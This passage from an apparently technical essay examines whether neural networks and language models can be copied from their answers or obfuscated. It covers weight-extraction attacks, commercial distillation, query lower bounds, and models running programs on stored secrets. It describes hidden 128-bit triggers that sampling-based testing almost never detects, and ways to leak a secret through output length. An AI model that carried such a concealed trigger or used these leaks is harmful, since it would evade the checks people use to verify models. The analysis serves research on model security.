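Choosing a larger rank makes the mismatch worse. Each doubling of the rank lowers the measured error by about 7%, while the condition requires it to fall by at least half. At that rate, halving the error requires increasing the rank by a factor of 1,024. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge the difference in exponents but still regard their theorem as the first complete learning guarantee for a plausible model of modern language models. A simplified version of their algorithm also learned a rank-4,000 copy of TinyStories-8M, a very small language model, and the copy wrote readable, if clumsy, stories.

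Even if a language model met the theorem's condition, the copy could lack a secret that the model contains. Suppose a model writes 129 bits, each a fair coin toss, except that the last bit is almost certainly 1 if the first 128 match a secret string α. For histories of any one length, only the row for the beginning of α has nonzero entries, so the matrix has rank 1. The rank could not be lower unless the secret were removed, yet an attacker can find that row only by guessing α. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* describes the same obstacle in general terms. Its learning algorithm is not guaranteed to find the full rank, because part of the rank may come from very rare sequences that no algorithm will encounter.

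### Distillation of commercial models

Companies already copy language models on a large scale by a cruder method called distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this without permission. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and have developed their own models faster and more cheaply as a result.

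China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation as groundless and called distillation a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of using the output of American models for training, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

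If the agencies are right, a developer can acquire much of a leading model's useful behavior from its answers to a tiny fraction of possible questions. This supports the view that most of what language models do can be learned from queries. But distillation falls far short of exact reconstruction. Suppose a company collected 10 billion tokens from a vocabulary of about 130,000. Each token carries at most 17 bits of information, so the total is at most 170 billion bits. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights has 1.6 trillion bits, over nine times as many, so the answers could not determine the weights unless the weights were highly redundant. A developer who distills a model does not need the exact weights, and has no reason to look for rare inputs on which the original behaves strangely.

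### Networks that no one can learn from queries

Some networks are hard to reconstruct no matter which queries the attacker chooses. But *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for reconstructing any ReLU network with one hidden layer. This is consistent with the finding that anyone who can submit real numbers as inputs can recover the one-unit trigger's secret.

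Chen and colleagues proved in 2022, under cryptographic assumptions, that the advantage disappears at some constant depth, because deeper networks can clean up their inputs first. Nobody knows the smallest depth at which this happens. They note that finding it seems to require knowing the shallowest circuits that can compute pseudorandom functions, which is a long-standing open problem.

Without any cryptographic assumption, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, proved a limit for copies that must be accurate on every input. They consider networks with d inputs between 0 and 1, L layers of at most 3d units, and weights no larger than c. To guarantee an error of at most 1/1,024 everywhere, any algorithm needs at least

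2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

queries, even if it chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. With d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7, this comes to about 10^160, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If a small error on average is enough, the number of queries only has to grow polynomially with d. The reason for the difference is easy to see in the trigger function. A small network can be zero almost everywhere and have a narrow spike in one place, and queries that miss the spike reveal nothing about it.

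Ordinary training shows the same difference between average and worst-case accuracy on a small scale. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, almost 70 times as large.

These proofs rely on networks designed to be hard, so they do not contradict the successful attacks. The attacks succeeded on particular networks, most of them trained in the ordinary way, in which nearly every unit switched often enough for the attacker to notice. Berner and colleagues say that a restricted class of networks may be learnable to high accuracy everywhere if the algorithm can use some knowledge about the class. Trained networks may be such a class, but nobody has identified a property shared by all or nearly all of them that would let an attacker rule out a hidden spike.

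### One secret input among 2^128

Researchers usually check a copy by comparing it with the original on a sample of inputs. This works well for measuring how useful the copy is, but it says almost nothing about a secret trigger. Suppose the original network reads 128 bits and returns β on one secret input α, and the copy agrees with it on every input except α. There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible inputs. The chance that a random test includes α is the number of test inputs divided by this total:

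| Test | Number of inputs | Chance of including α |
|---|---|---|
| A sample as large as the one in Ito and colleagues' test | 100,000 | 3 in 10^34 |
| As many inputs as the queries in their largest attack | 106 billion | 3 in 10^28 |
| A billion inputs per second for 10 billion years | 3 × 10^26 | 1 in 10^12 |

Even perfect agreement on a sample does not prove that two networks compute the same function. If they agree on 100,000 random inputs, we can conclude with 95% confidence that they disagree on fewer than about 3 in 100,000 of all inputs. For 128-bit inputs, that still allows disagreement on about 10^34 of them, and the counterexample to obfuscation requires only one input as its trigger.

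An obfuscator that published the copy would therefore fail the requirement to preserve the function. It also could not repair the copy by looking up α and β in the original code, because the trivial route is safe only when the published network depends only on the original's answers. An owner who needs the network to be right only on nearly all ordinary inputs could accept the copy. Obfuscation in this weaker sense may be possible for small networks that attackers can already extract, though it would not prevent copying.

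Recovering weights can give better evidence than sampling, because the attacker can check whether any unit is missing. Ito and colleagues recovered all 64 hidden units in both of the four-layer networks, so no unit remains that could hold an undiscovered trigger. In the six-layer network trained on MNIST, the attack missed three of the 96 hidden units because they were on for at most 1% of random inputs. Rates of agreement do not show whether units are missing. The copy missing three units gave the same label as the original 99.9% of the time, while the complete copy of the four-layer MNIST network did so only 98.5% of the time, probably because of small numerical errors.

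The three missing units are almost certainly harmless by-products of training. But the attackers could tell that units were missing only because they knew every layer's width in advance. A method that infers the width from the units it detects switching would probably have missed them.

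## Deployed language models that run programs and hold secrets

Large language models are too big for anyone to reconstruct exactly, and two of their abilities resemble the parts of the counterexample. They can follow a program that a user types in, and they can hold strings that most queries never bring out, as the experiments with planted secrets showed. In the proof, C returns β on input α, and D runs a submitted program on α and checks whether the result is β. A language model that had memorized α and β could in principle do both. Suppose that it always picks the most likely next token, so that it computes a fixed function. To defeat black-box obfuscation, it would have to meet five conditions:

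1. It runs submitted programs correctly on a string stored in its weights.
2. Someone who has its code can submit that code to it, whole or gate by gate.
3. It makes so few errors that the attack still works.
4. Its answers give away neither α nor β.
5. Training on natural data produces the whole arrangement, with secrets that differ from run to run.

### How well models trace code without tools

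Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, tested models on 400 cases built from 371 Python and C++ programs. The models had no tools and could not run code. For each case, a model had to predict the program's output on a short run and on a longer one, as well as the values of certain variables at two points in the longer run, one during a loop and one just after it. In one case, the short run goes through the loop 5 times and the long run 1,002 times.

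| Model | Written reasoning | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables during loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The longer runs also involve different branches and values, so length may not explain the whole drop. The best model correctly answered 6 of 120 questions on an optimization routine from the Python library NetworkX.

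Writing out steps makes the largest difference, because a model that answers directly has to do the work in a single pass through its layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) measures the longest chain of dependent operations a model can carry out without producing readable text. This maximum grows in proportion to the number of layers but only logarithmically with the length of the text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 21,235 operations for Gemma 4 26B A4B, an open Google model, with 256,000 tokens of text.

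In practice, models that answer directly fail long before that. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to add the numbers for a series of those words. Without written steps, even very large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers. With written steps, GPT-5 handled 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432.

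Even with written steps, accuracy falls as programs get longer. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models on arithmetic procedures. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. Accuracy also fell by 24 percentage points when steps could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones. This matters for running a circuit because a gate may need a value computed much earlier.

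Many of the errors occur because the models lose track of the program. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, studied Meta's Code World Model, a model trained on records of running Python programs. The task was to follow five variables through up to 128 reassignments. Accuracy fell sharply beyond 64 steps, mostly because the model wrote the wrong next command. When Rahmani supplied the correct command each time, accuracy was still 90% after 128 steps. *CTE-Bench* (2026) reports a similar effect for predicting the responses of software services that keep internal records. Four models scored 54% to 62% when they received the correct earlier responses, and 23% to 33% when they relied on their own.

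The proof needs a program that is right on nearly every input, and a high average score can hide failures on some inputs. GPT-5.2 predicted the output of short Python functions with 99.1% accuracy on a standard test. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, found that its accuracy fell to 79.6% when they changed the inputs, and that it was right on all ten changed inputs for only 56% of the functions. Gemini 3 Pro was 99.4% accurate on the changed inputs and got all ten right for 97% of the functions.

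These tests provide little evidence about cryptographic programs. To build a set of hard but predictable tests, *CodeAlchemy* (2026) removed programs with cryptographic hashes or seeded random number generators, because they require too much computation. D would have to carry out operations of this kind. Even with those programs removed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted only 5.6% of the traces exactly.

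All of these experiments also put the program's input in the prompt, so none tests whether a model can run a submitted program on a string stored only in its weights, which is what D does with α.

### The model's own code does not fit in its input

In the simplest form of the attack, the attacker runs the obfuscated program on its own code. Several leading models in 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, accept about a million tokens of input, according to *SimuVerity* (2026). Each token carries at most 17 bits, so the longest input carries at most about 17 million bits. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights has about 94,000 times as many. Kimi-K2.5, an open model with 1.1 trillion weights, would need about a million inputs of that length to hold its weights at 16 bits each.

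A model whose code did fit could have only about a million weights. That is barely enough for an embedding table that stores eight numbers for each token in a vocabulary of 130,000, and real models use thousands per token.

An attacker could submit only the small part of the model that stores α and β, and this could work on an ordinary network. But the proof requires an attack that works on any code that computes the same function, and after obfuscation that part may be impossible to separate from the rest.

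For circuits the mismatch is unavoidable, because widening the input makes the circuit larger. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so its designer can lengthen the input while adding few or no weights. The million-token limit is therefore a practical one, and a model with a long enough input could in principle take its own code as input.

### Written steps and programs with unbounded input

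A transformer that writes out its steps resembles a Turing machine, a standard model of a computer that applies a fixed set of rules to a tape of unlimited length. The first proof by Barak and colleagues covers Turing machines, because the function D in that proof can accept a program of any length.

Researchers have hand-built transformers that work this way. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer can run programs for a simplified ordinary computer by writing out changes to the computer's memory. In *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), the transformer finds the current value at a memory address by looking up the most recent entry for that address in its transcript. *Loom* (2026) describes a seven-layer interpreter by Tzamos that runs programs in WebAssembly, a low-level language used by web browsers. A user supplies the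 program as input tokens.

The transcript does not have to fit into the model's input. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that a model with a short input can simulate a Turing machine if simple software lets it read and write an external memory. Each step of the machine takes a constant number of calls to the model. An agent with access to files could in principle read its own weights from a disk, a little at a time.

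Deployed models have limits on both input and output. *GVS5H* (2026) reports that the providers of Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 limit a single response to 128,000 tokens. A network with 100 billion weights performs about 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token it produces. If a model of this size simulated itself and wrote only one token per operation, it would need about 1.6 million full-length responses to compute a single token.

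Written steps make the design of a language model more like the unbounded case, but a model with fixed limits still computes a function with bounded input, so the relevant proof is the one for circuits.

### Errors over 100 trillion gates

The proof for circuits avoids the size problem by having the attacker submit one gate at a time. The language model would then have to compute E, Hom and B, the three parts of D, using a secret key.

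Here the code that contains C is the whole obfuscated model, and the attacker sends Hom one query for each of its gates. If a multiplication and an addition together take about 1,000 gates, a network with 100 billion weights needs about 10^14 gates to produce one token.

If each gate is correct with probability p and errors are independent, all N gates are correct with probability p^N. Sinha and colleagues solve for the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to s, which is ln(s)/ln(p).

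| Chance of an error at each gate | Gates until success falls to 50% | Chance of completing a million gates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 1 in 10^4365 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 | 1 in 10^43 |
| 1 in a million | 693,147 | 37% |
| 1 in a billion | 693 million | 99.9% |

For an even chance of completing 10^14 gates, the error rate would have to be about 7 in 10^15.

By the same formula, GPT-5's result on the addition task corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues found that the real error rate is not constant. Models that don't reason before answering become more likely to make mistakes when the text already contains mistakes they made earlier. Reasoning models did not show this effect. Larger models are more accurate at each step, but *LEAD* (2026) notes that their errors still compound over long tasks.

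A gate in the attack is also much harder than an addition. With AES as the pseudorandom function, Hom runs the cipher about four times for each gate, and each run takes more than 1,000 operations on bytes. At one error per 10,000 operations, about a third of the gates would have at least one error. The attacker would not notice these errors, because the answers are encrypted.

Errors would not necessarily defeat the attacker, who could compute each value several times through Hom and take a majority vote, as engineers can do to make circuits tolerate some faulty gates. This requires many more queries. It works if errors are rare and random, but not if the model makes the same mistake every time.

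An owner could remove most of the errors by letting the model call ordinary software to run the cipher. But the software would do the exact computation that the proof requires, so this would not show that training had produced that computation.

### A program that prints the secret

If the model could run every submitted program on α without error, a user could submit a program that prints its input, and the model would print α. The user could then send α to the part that acts as C and get β.

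The simulator in the definition of obfuscation can make the same two queries, so it can tell a model that contains C from one that contains Z, the program that always returns zeros, as easily as an attacker who holds the weights. For this pair of secrets, the code no longer reveals more than queries do.

The D in the proof does not reveal α, because it returns only 1 or 0. When D runs a program that copies its input, the program outputs α, which is not β, so D returns 0. In the circuit version, Hom encrypts its results. A language model would likewise have to run any program while revealing only whether the result was β.

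Training the model never to print α would not be enough. A user could submit a program that prints α's bits in reverse order or flips every bit. The model's written steps could also reveal α, since a model that traces a program normally writes down the program's input.

Hiding the steps would still reveal how many there were. A program could stop at once if the first bit of α is 0 and otherwise count to 1,000. A customer who pays by the token could tell which had happened, and 128 such programs, one for each bit, would reveal all of α. The same problem arises for Turing machines, because Barak and colleagues let the querier learn how long a program runs. D must therefore take the same time for every program it runs.

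The owner could add software that returns only "yes" or "no" after a fixed delay. This would protect α from these programs, but the owner would again have added the protection after training.

### Secrets in the prompt

Developers often give a deployed model a system prompt, which is instructions that the software places before each user's text. Putting α, β and a key in this prompt would be much easier than training them into the weights. Whether the prompt then counts as part of the code depends on what the owner hands over.

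If the owner releases only the weights, the prompt is an input, and an obfuscator for the weights does not have to hide it. If the owner releases a package that always adds the same hidden prompt, the package computes a function of the user's text alone, so the prompt is part of its code. The obfuscator would then have to hide both the prompt and the weights.

No sharp technical line separates a model's weights from its prompt. A model computes the same values from a fixed prompt every time, so the owner can store those values with the weights. Information can also move from the weights into the context. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) constructs a transformer that stores a program in its weights, writes the program into its own context, and then runs it.

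This matters if models become reliable at running programs. A prompt of a few thousand tokens can hold the code of a cipher, a key, α and β. If a model could follow every prompt of that length exactly, some packages made from it would contain C joined to D, and no obfuscator could work for all such packages. This would be true even though the model itself was trained on ordinary data.

But as with a hand-built network, the owner of such a package wrote the part that defeats obfuscation, so the package does not show that training would produce such a part.

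Even the ability to run programs comes partly from artificial data. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which training an 8-billion-parameter version of the Code World Model on records of Python programs raised its accuracy on short functions from 44.6% to 73.9%. Its developers made those records to teach it how programs run.

### What a model's behavior can reveal

Training can produce networks that run many short programs, as the tracing experiments show, and networks that store arbitrary strings, as the memorization experiments show. Neither kind of experiment shows a network running a submitted program with a stored string as the secret input.

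Ordinary use could hardly show that a network has no hidden function. Random tests almost never hit a 128-bit trigger, and real users are even less likely to send one because they have no reason to type it. Inspecting the weights might not help either if the owner obfuscated the network before release.

Poor results on tracing tests do not rule out a hidden function either. Those tests measure how well a model follows unfamiliar programs, usually by writing out steps. The counterexample could instead be a separate set of weights that computes one fixed function exactly in a single pass, so a model could contain it and still make mistakes on a ten-line Python program. The hand-built version would take up about 0.12% of a model with 100 billion weights.
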